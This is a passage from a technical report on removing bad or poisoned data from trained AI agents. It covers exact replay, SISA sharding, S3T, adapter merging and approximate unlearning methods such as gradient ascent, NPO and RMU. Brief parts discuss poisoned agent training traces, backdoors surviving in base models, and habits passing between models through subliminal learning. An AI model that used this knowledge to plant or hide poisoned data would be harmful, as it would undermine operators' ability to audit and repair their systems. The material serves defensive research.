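When every example used for a step is in the forget set, the replay skips that step. Taking the step with a gradient of zero would still change the model, because X used AdamW, a common version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW's running averages of earlier gradients would also keep moving the weights.

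The optimizer's running averages have to come from the same checkpoint as the weights, because the current averages would carry over some of the bad data's influence. Resetting the averages to zero avoids that, but training then proceeds differently than it would with the saved averages. Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its recent size. On the first step after a reset, the only recent gradient is the current one, so almost every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. X therefore counts a replay as exact only if the weights and the optimizer's values both match.

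To test the system, X first ran each deletion with the bad examples' slots set to zero weight and recorded a hash of the result, a short code that changes if any bit changes. He then deleted the examples from the replay's copy of the data and ran the replay. The results matched exactly for all three models:

| Model | Examples deleted | Values in the model | Original run | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
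| Pythia 160M | 1,013 of 20,256 | 162 million | 370 s | 311 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 400 of 4,000 | 1.50 billion | 1,723 s | 1,715 s |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,013 of 20,256 | 2.78 billion | 3,183 s | 3,136 s |

The deleted examples were scattered through the run, so all three replays started from the beginning and saved little time. The 160M model's replay was faster mainly for some reason other than the deletion, since a rerun with nothing deleted also took only 320 seconds. For that model, X also obtained exact matches whether the deleted examples were all early, all in the middle or all late in the run.

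X used only one GPU per run and kept the hardware and software the same for the replay. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In the 16-bit format that X used, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. X did not test training one model on many GPUs, where a replay would also have to combine the gradients from different GPUs in the same order.

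The operator also has to start logging before any bad data is used, because the order, seeds and learning rates of earlier updates can't be reconstructed later. X did not test a series of deletion requests, but an agent's operator may find more bad data after the first repair. The replay also shared most of its code with the run it had to match, so an error in the shared code would have affected both and gone unnoticed. The training data was fixed text, with no rewards and no episodes collected during training.

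A rerun that starts from a clean checkpoint and never trains on the forget set is exact unlearning, even if rounding makes the result slightly different. Bit-exact replay makes the removal easier to check, because anyone with the same log, data and equipment can repeat it and compare hashes. An operator can test the log before an emergency by replaying a few past updates with nothing deleted, which takes little compute. If the hashes don't match, the log is incomplete.

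### Why the same retained data can give different models

Even with the seeds and data order fixed, the retrained reference model depends on how the trainer handles the gaps left by the deleted examples.

The one-weight model now trains with two examples per batch, summed gradients and a learning rate of 0.25. Four examples arrive with targets 10, 2, 4 and 6, in that order, and the first is bad. The original run takes the weight from 0 to 3 and then to 4. If the replay leaves the bad example's slot empty, the first step uses only the 2 and the second uses the 4 and the 6, so the weight goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 2.75. If the trainer instead packs the remaining examples into full batches, the first step uses the 2 and the 4 and the second uses the 6, so the weight goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.625.

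Both runs used the same three good examples in the same order and left out the bad one, so neither result is more correct than the other.

X measured this on the 160-million-parameter model. He compared three ways of leaving out the deleted examples: replacing them with dummies, dropping them, which made some batches smaller, and repacking the remaining examples into full batches. The table shows the Euclidean distance between each result's weights and those of the exact target.

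| Examples deleted | Share of steps rerun | Dummies | Smaller batches | Repacked batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 100% | 0 | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80.3% | 0 | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late | 40.8% | 0 | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, scattered | 100% | 0 | 3.24 | 3.19 |

A distance of 3.2 across 162 million weights means a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight. The distance depended much more on how long the runs had been diverging than on how many examples were missing. Deleting 20 early examples produced about the same distance as deleting 1,013 scattered ones. The distances don't show which model performs better, and X did not use them to judge performance.

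Operators should choose a target based on the purpose of the repair. If they have to show an auditor exactly what happened, replacing the bad examples with dummies is useful because it defines a single model that the auditor can reproduce. Repacking the remaining examples is just as good if they only want a working agent without the bad data. X, following earlier research, points out that nobody can prove from the weights alone that a model never saw an example, so in either case the evidence of removal is the record of the procedure.

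Exact removal also doesn't guarantee a visible change in behavior. After X deleted 400 question-and-answer examples about fictional authors from the Llama model's training, the average probability the model gave to the deleted answers was 0.167, compared with 0.168 before. The original training used a very low learning rate, so the model may have barely learned those answers from it. X did not test the model before that training, so his results can't show whether this was the case.

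For an agent, the target is ambiguous in a second way. A refund agent that had never learned the faulty rule would have refused some late refund requests, received different replies and collected different episodes. A replay uses the logged conversations, so its target is the model that would result from the same history with some episodes removed. The logs can't be used to train the agent that would exist if the fault had never occurred, because they don't contain the conversations that agent would have had.

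In reinforcement learning, deleting one attempt can change the scores of others, because some methods score each attempt by comparing its reward with the average of several attempts at the same task. If four attempts have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and each success scores 0.5 above it. If the operator deletes one of the successes because it was false, the average falls to one third and the other success scores two thirds above it. The operator therefore has to recompute the scores of the remaining attempts, not just give the deleted attempt a weight of zero.

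### Episodes from a later version of the agent

After a rollback to update 35, the refund agent has to learn from episodes that versions 36 to 59 collected. Those versions behaved differently from the restored agent, which matters a great deal for some training methods.

The source of the recorded actions matters least for supervised fine-tuning, where the calculation is the same whether an action came from the restored agent, a later version or a person. Operators already train agents on human demonstrations. If a later version found a good way to look up an order, the restored agent can imitate that method.

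Imitation leaves some gaps. If a later version has stopped making a mistake that the restored agent still makes, its episodes contain no examples of recovering from that mistake. Larchenko had this problem with the initial demonstrations for his clothes-folding system. They contained no failures or recoveries, so they were good for refining the robot's movements but poor for teaching it to rescue a badly folded shirt. Imitation can also pass on the fault itself, since some of the recorded actions are derived data.

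Reusing the later version's log requires more care in on-policy reinforcement learning, which assumes that the model being trained chose the actions. Suppose the later version took a certain action half the time and received a penalty for it, while the restored agent takes that action once in 1,000 times. The penalty would be common in the old log but rare in the restored agent's own new episodes. Training on the log without correcting for this difference would mostly discourage an action the agent almost never takes.

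The standard correction, called importance sampling, multiplies each action's contribution by

w = π_restored(a | s) / π_logged(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that a version of the agent takes action a in situation s. For the penalised action, w is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so its influence falls by a factor of 500.

The correction becomes unreliable over long episodes because a full correction multiplies the ratios of all the actions together. An episode with 20 actions has a weight of about 87 if each ratio is 1.25, but about 0.01 if each is 0.8. A few episodes then dominate the update. Common methods apply the ratio to each token separately and limit its effect outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2. This makes training more stable, but many of the old actions then contribute little or nothing.

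The operator also needs π_logged, the probability that the earlier version gave to each action it took. If the log doesn't include these probabilities, the operator can recover them only by loading the version that collected the episode, which may be one of the contaminated checkpoints the operator meant to delete.

Fresh collection avoids these problems because the restored agent trains on its own new episodes, either by going back to work or by attempting old tasks again in a test environment. For an agent trained by on-policy reinforcement learning, this is usually the better choice if the rollback spans many updates. If it spans only one or two, the versions differ little and the correction should be enough. The agent can also catch up by first imitating good episodes from the log, then continue with reinforcement learning on new ones.

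### Systems that restart from an old checkpoint on purpose

Some developers return to an old checkpoint even when nothing is wrong with the data. Their experience is the best available evidence on whether a restored agent can learn from episodes collected by later versions of itself.

Larchenko restored an earlier checkpoint four times while building his folding system, three times in the first round of the competition and once in the second. Each time, he went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and continued training it on everything collected since, including episodes from the newer checkpoints. He did this to escape local optima, which are habits that small training steps can't improve even though better ones exist, and he found that it reliably worked. His system came first of 62 teams in the simulated round, with 79.6% of folds successful, and second in the final with real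 robots.

Larchenko warns that he made few controlled comparisons, so it is unclear how much the rollbacks contributed. They did not prevent a winning result, which is mild evidence that a restored agent can use episodes from later versions. But he kept all the data, so an operator who copied his method after a contamination would retrain the clean checkpoint on the bad episodes.

His training method suits old episodes better than ordinary reinforcement learning does. It estimates each action's advantage (how much better the action turned out than the model predicted) and trains more often on actions with a high advantage. It trains on an action at the top of the advantage scale about 55 times as often as on one at the bottom. The method never pushes the model away from bad actions, so it doesn't need the ratio w.

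The same sampling rule would magnify the effect of a faulty reward, because episodes with falsely high scores would be among those sampled most often. The advantages also depend partly on predictions the model made while collecting the episode. Contamination may make these predictions wrong too, so the operator should recompute them with the clean checkpoint or rely only on whether the task succeeded. Larchenko's system already relies more on the final outcome as episodes get older.

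Larchenko says that a robot model from Physical Intelligence restarts from the same checkpoint at every iteration, and the company's paper, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), confirms this. The model folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. In each iteration, the robots collect new episodes of a task, and the developers add them to all the earlier ones. They then fine-tune the original pre-trained checkpoint on the whole collection instead of continuing to train the version that collected the latest episodes.

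Amin and colleagues give a slightly different reason for restarting than Larchenko does. They found that it helped to avoid drift, a gradual departure from the original model over many iterations, but they add that continuing from the latest model might also work well. They don't report a direct comparison of the two. They also found that a single iteration was often enough for a large improvement, so the method has had little testing over long histories.

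Their training method uses supervised learning to handle old episodes. A second model, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The software uses these estimates to label each recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The robot model learns to imitate all the actions together with their labels, and it receives the positive label when it is deployed. It can therefore learn from good and bad actions taken by any earlier version of the model, without the ratio w. On the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

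Amin and colleagues also found that this worked much better than a method based on policy gradients, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. Part of the reason is that the probability of an action is hard to calculate for their robot model. Language models calculate these probabilities routinely, so the advantage may be smaller for a language-model agent.

Restarting every time makes bad data easier to remove, as it does in Atreja and colleagues' system, because the operator can delete the bad episodes from the collection and run the next iteration as usual. The starting checkpoint has to be clean, and the value function has to be retrained too. If it learned from bad episodes, it may have mislabelled good actions in any of the remaining ones. Human corrections need a separate check, since the software always labels them positive, even when the person made a mistake.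 Derived data also remains a problem, because the collection includes everything that contaminated versions of the robot did.

The clearest language-model case is in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model with one trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active at a time. The developers periodically paused reinforcement learning, fine-tuned a clean checkpoint on answers the model had already produced, and resumed from the fine-tuned checkpoint. This is the mixed approach of imitation followed by fresh data collection, at a much larger scale than in the robot systems.

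Microsoft AI preferred answers from later checkpoints for the imitation stage because early answers came from a weaker model. After a contamination, an operator who did the same would choose the wrong data, since the latest episodes are the most skilled but also the most likely to carry the fault. The refund agent's operator could freely use episodes from before update 41 for imitation. For skills learned later, it would be safer to have the restored agent make new attempts and to check them with a corrected test.

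## Sharded training for cheap exact removal

Replay may have to rerun most of an agent's training if the first bad example came early. Sharded training reduces this work by confining each example to one of several separately trained components.

The operator has to choose sharded training before the bad data arrives, because nobody can later separate a single model into clean and contaminated parts.

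### How SISA works

The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) developed it for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. They wanted companies to be able to honour people's requests to delete their data. They did not address poisoned data because they thought it didn't need such a strict guarantee.

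Suppose the refund shop trains a classifier that only decides whether to grant a refund, using 20,000 past decisions. With 20 shards of 50 slices, SISA works like this:

1. Divide the decisions at random into 20 shards of 1,000, so that each decision is in exactly one shard.
2. Train one component on each shard. The components never exchange gradients or weights, so a decision can affect only its own component.
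3. Divide each shard into 50 slices of 20 decisions. Train the component on slice 1 and save it, then train it on slices 1 and 2 and save it again, and continue until it has trained on all 50.
4. For each new refund request, get an answer from every component and take the majority.

To remove a decision in slice 30 of shard 7, the operator loads component 7 as it was after slice 29, deletes the decision from the slice and repeats training stages 30 to 50. The other 19 components stay as they are. This is exact unlearning, since no component still in use has trained on the deleted decision.

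The rule for combining the answers shouldn't depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training an extra model to weight the components. This improved accuracy only modestly, and the operator would have had to retrain this model too whenever someone deleted an example it had learned from.

### What a removal costs

Let S be the number of shards and R the number of slices in each. Without slices, removing one example means retraining on one shard, which is 1/S of the data.

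Slices reduce this further. In stage i, the component trains on the first i slices, so the cost of the stage is proportional to i. The operator has to repeat stage i if the bad example is in one of the first i slices, which has a probability of i/R. The expected share of the component's training to repeat is therefore

Σ i · (i/R) / Σ i = (2R + 1)/(3R) = 2/3 + 1/(3R)

where both sums run from 1 to R. With 50 slices, this is about 67%. Even with very many slices the average saving is only a third, because the late stages are the largest and the operator almost always has to repeat them. With 20 shards of 50 slices, one removal takes about 3.4% of the computation of full retraining, which makes it about 30 times faster.

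The advantage shrinks quickly when there are several removals to do at once. If K bad examples are at random positions, a given shard escapes all of them with a probability of (1 − 1/S)ᴷ, so the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ

When K is three times S, this is about 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues found the same limit in experiments, where sharding stopped saving time once requests exceeded about three times the number of shards.

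The table shows their main results with 20 shards of 50 slices each. The predicted speed-ups combine the two effects above and account for shards with several bad examples, which have to restart from the earliest one.

| Dataset | Removals | Predicted speed-up | Reported speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.2 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.2 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
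| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes) | 39 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 19.45 points |

The speed-up was lower on ImageNet mainly because there were more removals, not because the task was harder. On a smaller version of ImageNet, four removals gave a speed-up of 8.01×.

The accuracy loss depends on the task. ImageNet has about 1,281 photos per class, so each of 20 shards gets about 64 per class. The 19.45-point loss is in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses.

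These results are from 2019, and the components learned from scratch. When Bourtoule and colleagues started each component from a model already trained on ImageNet and trained it on a different image task, using ten shards lowered top-1 accuracy by only about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1 point. An agent also starts from a trained base model, so its accuracy loss may be closer to these figures. But every component then contains the base model, so retraining one shard can't remove a backdoor that was already in the base model.

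In all three main experiments, the removals were only about 0.003% of the data, but poisoning can involve far more. Boisvert and colleagues needed to corrupt up to 2% of an agent's training traces, which would be 400 episodes out of 20,000. If those 400 were scattered at random, they would almost certainly reach all 20 shards, and the operator would have to retrain everything.

Grouping the data most likely to be removed can reduce retraining. In one simulation, Bourtoule and colleagues assumed that people in some countries were more likely to request deletion and put their data into fewer, smaller shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards.

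### A chain of updates as a single shard

A chain of ordinary fine-tuning updates with saved checkpoints resembles one shard with many slices. The refund agent has 60 slices after 60 nightly updates, and rollback and replay corresponds to restarting from an earlier slice.

The amount of retraining differs slightly because SISA trains on the earlier slices again at every stage, while an agent's update may use only the new batch. If the batches are the same size, removing one random example means repeating about half the chain on average, compared with about two thirds in SISA. SISA saves only the weights between stages, whereas replaying an agent's updates may require saving the whole training state.

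Unlike an agent's batches, SISA's slices all exist before training begins, so the operator can shuffle the data or put the riskiest examples last, where removing them requires the least retraining. An agent's fifth batch doesn't exist until the agent has trained on the first four, and its contents depend on what the agent learned from them. Repeating the later updates without a bad example therefore doesn't remove the later data that example influenced.

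### SISA with adapters

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA saves 1,000 copies of the model. Storing them is manageable for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. Lizzo and Heck (2026) conclude in *Unlearning in LLMs* that such methods are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage.

In *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022) reduced storage by freezing the base model and saving only the adapters, which held 1–5% of the parameters. They tested this version, SISA-A, with five shards and 16 removals, using BERT, an older language model, to label text.

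| Task | Accuracy, one model | Accuracy, SISA-A | Retraining, one model | Retraining, SISA-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93% | 92% | 1,580 s | 147 s |
| Duplicate questions | 82% | 80% | 1,750 s | 145 s |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 75% | 70% | 1,868 s | 145 s |

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues claim a hundredfold speed-up, but these times show a factor of 11 to 13. SISA-A did noticeably worse than ordinary fine-tuning when there was little training data. The researchers suspect that the components overfitted by training repeatedly on the same few examples.

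Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, go further with S3T, a method that can remove an example without immediate retraining. Each time it adds a slice of data, S3T trains a different group of layers in the model's stack. With four slices, it first trains LoRA adapters in the top quarter of the layers on slice 1. It then freezes those adapters and trains the ones in the next quarter down on slices 1 and 2, and so on. Adapters further down stay off until they are trained.

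If someone deletes an example from slice 3, the operator switches off the adapters from stages 3 and 4. This returns the model to exactly its state after stage 2, before it trained on slice 3. A deletion from slice 1 requires switching off all the adapters, so S3T trains several copies of each component with the slices in different orders. The table shows which slices still contribute to each of four copies after two deletions.

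| Order of the slices | After a deletion from slice 1 | After another from slice 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | none |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |

If the component had been trained only in the original order, it would have lost all its fine-tuning after the first deletion. With four orders, the operator can use the copy that learned from slices 2, 3 and 4. After the second deletion, slices 2 and 4 are both intact, but the best remaining copies each rely on a single slice. S3T therefore postpones retraining but loses some of the training on good data.

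Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measure this with the deletion rate, the expected number of random deletions before no component works and the whole system needs retraining. A SISA system that never retrains fails when every shard has had a deletion from its first slice. If j shards still have an intact first slice, the next deletion hits one of these slices with a probability of j/(SR), so the average wait is SR/j deletions. Adding up the waits gives

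SR · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/S)

With B orders that each begin with a different slice, deletions have to hit all SB first slices, so the sum continues to 1/(SB). For 5 shards of 32 slices, this gives about 365 deletions for SISA and 685 for S3T with eight orders. Training more orders than there are slices doesn't increase the deletion rate, because every slice already comes first in some copy.

In the experiment with this set-up, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA, somewhat less than the formula suggests. The advantage grew to 2.3 times with more shards and 3 times with more slices. Over 1,000 deletions on an image task, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and retraining after every deletion took 25 times as long. In another test, using six orders instead of one raised the deletion rate from 66 to 124. The six sets of adapters took up 1.26 GB, about the size of the model.

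Before any deletions, S3T was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% with S3T and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, and Llama 3 8B scored 59.6% with S3T and 59.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. But Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% before any fine-tuning, so the test mostly measures what the base model already knew. These scores are therefore weak evidence that S3T would preserve a skill an agent learned only from its own episodes.

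The number of layers also limits how many slices S3T can use. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used four slices with eight layers each. An agent updated every night would fill them in four nights, unless the operator combined several weeks of updates into one slice. Using fewer layers per slice makes room for more slices, but this reduced accuracy in a test on a smaller model.

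### Merging adapters into one model

Instead of running every component and combining the answers, an operator can add their weight changes together to make one model. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, use this for exact removal. They fine-tune the base model separately on each source of data, such as one person's posts. If M₀ is the base model and τᵢ is the change in weights from source i, the merged model is

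M = M₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T

To remove source 2, the operator subtracts τ₂. The result is exactly what merging the other sources would have given.

Subtraction works here, unlike in the one-weight model, because training on each source starts from the same base model. Suppose the weight starts at 0 again, and we train a separate copy on the bad example and on each of the two good ones. The bad example moves its copy to 5 and each good example moves its copy to 1, so the merged weight is 7. Subtracting 5 leaves 2, the sum of the two good changes. Nothing else needs correcting, because neither good change depended on the bad example.

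Kuo and colleagues save storage by discarding the separate τs after merging. To remove a source, they train on it again to recreate its τ, which requires the same seeds, software and hardware as before. An operator with small LoRA adapters could instead keep them all and rebuild the merged model without the bad source's adapter.

Merging many models greatly reduces accuracy because their changes interfere with one another. When Kuo and colleagues merged 200 models, each trained on questions about a different fictional author, the merged model answered no more accurately than the base model. Their method, SIFT-Masks, avoids most of this loss. Before training, it randomly assigns each weight a direction, up or down, and for every source, training can move the weight only in that direction. It also saves a mask for each source, recording which weights changed when training on that source. When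 a request comes from a known source, SIFT-Masks applies the merged changes only to the weights in that source's mask.

With masks, the average probability of the right answer about the 200 authors was 99%. On a set of 100 medical papers, masks raised the score from 37.4 with plain merging to 80.7. Earlier masking methods compare each source with the merged model, so removing one source changes every mask. With 500 sources, that requires retraining on the other 499. SIFT-Masks retrains on only the source being removed. If all 500 sources were removed one after another, it would need about 1/250 as much retraining as a single model trained on everything.

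Any step that shares information between sources can break the guarantee in this way. An earlier method called APA also merges adapters, and according to *DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025), it keeps the model's normal speed. But APA groups similar data into the same shard, and Kuo and colleagues point out that removing one source could change the groups, so the operator might have to retrain everything.

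Masks also limit what an agent can learn from its users. If each customer of the refund agent were a separate source, a new customer would have no mask and would get the plain merged model. Kuo and colleagues found that accuracy on removed sources, which also have no mask, fell to the level of plain merging. Their tests covered up to 2,500 sources, but the main models had only 0.7 to 1.5 billion parameters, and none acted as an agent.

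### Running many components as one agent

An ensemble of n equal-sized components uses n times as much computation per request as one component. Adapters on a shared base model save memory, but each component must still process the text separately.

Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, compare this extra cost with the savings on removals. Let U be the cost of a removal by ordinary retraining and I the cost of answering one query with a single model. With n components, each removal saves U − U/n, but each query costs an extra nI − I. The two balance when the number of queries per removal is

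(U − U/n) / (nI − I) = U/(nI)

Suppose ordinary retraining takes as much compute as answering 2 million queries. Sharding into 20 components then saves compute only if there are fewer than 100,000 queries for every removal. Cursor's Tab model handled 400 million requests a day, so it would need more than 4,000 removals a day for sharding to save compute. An agent that handles a few important tasks and often has to delete data is a much better candidate for sharding.

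Combining the outputs is also harder for an agent than for a classifier. A majority vote works for "grant" or "refuse", but 20 components may write 20 different replies that are all good. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues see SISA's need to combine answers as a barrier to using their method with models that generate text.

The software can still average the components' probabilities for the next token, choose a token and repeat. Bourtoule and colleagues did something similar for single labels and found that it beat voting on ImageNet by 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy. Over a long episode, though, the components may follow different plans. If half the refund agent's components look up the order first and half ask the customer for a photo, the average may lead them into a situation that few of them were trained on. The operator could instead let one component write the messages and have all of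 them vote only on important actions, such as paying a refund.

Voting offers some protection against bad data that nobody has found yet, because one component with a backdoor can't outvote 19 clean ones. This protection disappears if most of the shards contain poisoned data, and merged models don't have it at all.

Splitting the data can also prevent the agent from combining lessons. One component may learn how to find orders from a partner shop, while another learns that these orders have a longer return period. Handling a late return from the partner shop requires both lessons, and a vote can't combine them because most components have learned neither. Splitting also leaves each component with few examples of rare cases. If the logs contain 40 examples of an unusual fraud, each of 20 components trains on about two.

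### When the shards share a collecting agent

Isolation assumes that the data in one shard doesn't depend on the other shards. This assumption is false if the ensemble acts together and the operator divides its episodes among the shards. A bad example changes one component, which changes what the ensemble does, and the resulting episodes go into every shard.

Two copies of the one-weight model, components A and B, illustrate this. Both start at 0, and the agent acts on their average. A bad example with a target of 10 goes into shard A and moves component A to 5, so the agent's next action is 2.5. The operator logs that action as a new example and puts it into shard B, where it moves component B to 1.25. When someone finds the bad example, the operator retrains A without it, which returns A to 0. But B stays at 1.25, although it never trained on the bad example and would still be at 0 if the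 bad example had never been added.

SISA's guarantee still holds for the deleted record. That may be enough for a customer who wants an address removed, provided that no later episode repeats it, but it isn't enough if the fault is a habit that the agent has been demonstrating in its own episodes. Subliminal learning works best between models that share a base model, as these components do, so the episodes could still pass on the habit even if a filter finds nothing wrong with them.

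None of these sharding studies tested agents that collect their own data, so how fast a fault would spread between shards is unknown. It might spread slowly if 19 clean components usually outvote the bad one. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion about whole systems in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey that covers agents. They find that testing a model alone can't establish that information is gone, because memory, copies and later updates may bring it back.

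S3T's reordering has the same weakness. After a deletion from slice 1, the best copy in the earlier table is the one trained on slices 2, 3 and 4. If the slices are an agent's successive batches, the agent had already trained on slice 1 when it collected the other three. All of the copy's training data may therefore be derived from the deleted example, even though the copy never trained on that example itself.

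### Keeping the shards separate

An operator can divide data into shards based on how bad data is likely to arrive. Sharding by source works well when one source produces many bad episodes. If 400 poisoned episodes all came from one website and went into one shard, the operator would retrain one component instead of 20. Sharding by source requires a log of which sources each episode used, and an episode that used several websites doesn't clearly belong in any one shard.

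Sharding by time gives each month its own adapter, trained from the base model. If the bad data arrived in March, the adapters for January and February are clean and can return to service immediately. The adapters for later months are suspect, because an agent that included the March adapter collected their training data. The operator must then choose, as after a rollback, between filtering those episodes and collecting new ones.

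With separate collection, each component handles its own share of the tasks and trains only on its own episodes. Only this arrangement stops derived data from crossing between shards. It also avoids the extra computation of a vote, because each request needs only one component. If one component trains on bad data, its later episodes may be contaminated, but the other shards stay clean as long as the components share nothing else. A shared memory, a reward model trained on all components' episodes, or a file that one component writes and another reads would break this isolation.

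The drawback of sharding is that each component learns from only a fraction of the agent's experience. This is most acceptable when the tasks divide naturally. A company that provides support agents to many shops could give each shop its own adapter, since every shop has its own refund rules and may want its data kept separate. A coding agent whose users all benefit from the same lessons would lose much more, because each component would miss what the others learned.

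Merging separately trained adapters could combine some of those lessons, but the merged model becomes a shared collector as soon as it starts work. Every adapter in it influences its episodes, so adding those episodes to the separate shards would break the isolation. The operator could keep them in their own shard and discard it whenever one of the merged adapters turns out to be bad. The original adapters would stay independent, but discarding the shard would remove everything the agent had learned since the merge.

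## Approximate unlearning on the current weights

Approximate unlearning can work even if the operator did not set up sharding before the bad data arrived and lacks the old checkpoint and good log that replay needs. The operator either trains the current weights briefly against the forget set or edits them directly. If this works, the agent keeps most of what it learned in later updates, and the repair takes a small fraction of the compute of retraining. But it is not guaranteed to work, and nobody can predict how close the result will come to the retrained reference.

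Most of the methods come from research on making language models forget facts or passages of text. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this research, found no commercial product that offered unlearning or claimed to use it.

### Running training in reverse

The simplest method is gradient ascent. It takes a batch F from the forget set and moves the weights in the opposite direction to ordinary training, which makes the batch less probable:

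θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · g(θₜ, F)

Gradient ascent is the ordinary update rule with the minus sign changed to a plus. It differs from subtracting the step that the bad example originally caused, because it uses the gradient at the current weights.

Gradient ascent easily overshoots in the one-weight model. After the bad example and the two good ones, the weight is 2.75, and the retrained reference is 1.5. The bad example's target is 10, so its gradient is now 2.75 − 10 = −7.25. One ascent step with the usual learning rate of 0.5 lowers the weight by 3.625 to −0.875, which is further from 1.5 than where it started. A second step takes it to about −6.3. A learning rate of about 0.17 would have reached 1.5 in one step, but the operator would need to know the retrained weight already to choose that rate.

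Language models have the same problem. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep making the bad text less probable indefinitely. If it runs too long, the model stops producing sensible text at all.

Gradient ascent also penalizes every word in a bad episode equally. When the refund agent wrongly granted a late refund, it also greeted the customer politely, looked up the order correctly and wrote a valid tool call. Gradient ascent on the whole episode makes these correct actions less likely along with the one wrong decision. Ren and colleagues describe several methods that apply gradient ascent only to selected words or passages. An agent's operator could do something similar by marking the faulty action in each episode.

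Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it goes. It compares the probability that the current model gives to a bad answer y with the probability the model gave it before unlearning began:

r = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

It then minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ) over the forget set, where β is a positive number that the operator chooses. The gradient of this expression is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by

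2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)

At the start r is 1, so the factor is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the factor falls to 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less probable, and to 0.18 once it is ten billion times less probable. Such large ratios can result from modest changes to each token. If each of an answer's 100 tokens becomes 20% less probable, the whole answer becomes about five billion times less probable. Ren and colleagues write that NPO's inventors proved it diverges exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. A variant called SimNPO drops the comparison with the old model and uses only the current probability.

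### Protecting what the model should keep

Both methods can damage skills that have nothing to do with the forget set. The usual protection is to add a second term to the loss, computed on retained examples:

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain

The number λ sets the weight of the second term. L_retain can be the ordinary training loss on those examples, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current model's predictions and those of the model before unlearning. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

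Ren and colleagues cite a finding that a model keeps more of its abilities when the retained examples have the same sentence structure as the forget set, because the retained examples then repair the damage to harmless words that both sets share. Ordinary refund episodes with the same tool calls would probably protect the refund agent's abilities better than general web text.

This term can also preserve the fault. If the retained episodes include unflagged late refunds, both versions of L_retain will train the agent to keep granting them. The KL version has a further weakness for an agent because it copies the contaminated model.

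### Scrambling the representation

Other methods change how the model represents a text internally. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, called its representation, and passes it on to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a few layers so that text from the forget set comes out as a meaningless random direction:

L = average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖² over the retained examples

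Here h(x) is the current representation of a text x, h_ref(x) is its representation before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far along u the representation should move. The first term scrambles the representations of texts in the forget set, and the second, weighted by α, keeps those of other texts as they were.

Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression, meaning the model may still contain the information but can no longer use it. That can be enough for dangerous knowledge, which the model should never discuss. It is a poor fit for the refund agent's fault, because a late refund request is a normal request that the retrained reference would understand and refuse. An agent trained with RMU on those episodes might not understand the request at all.

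### Calculating the change directly

Influence functions estimate the weights that retraining would have given. Suppose training has fully converged, so that the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Without the forget set they no longer do, and a single step of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to jump towards a minimum, gives the approximate new solution:

θ_new ≈ θ + H⁻¹ · Σ g(θ, z)

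The sum runs over the examples z in the forget set, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss on the retain set.

In the one-weight model, training on the targets 10, 2 and 2 until the weight stops changing gives their average, about 4.67. The bad example's gradient there is −5.33 and H is 2, so the formula moves the weight down by 2.67, to exactly 2. This is correct because retraining to convergence on the two good examples also gives 2. But an agent that has trained on each example only once has not converged. Its weight is 2.75, and the formula moves it to −0.875, the same overshoot as gradient ascent. An agent that takes in new data every night is closer to this unconverged case.

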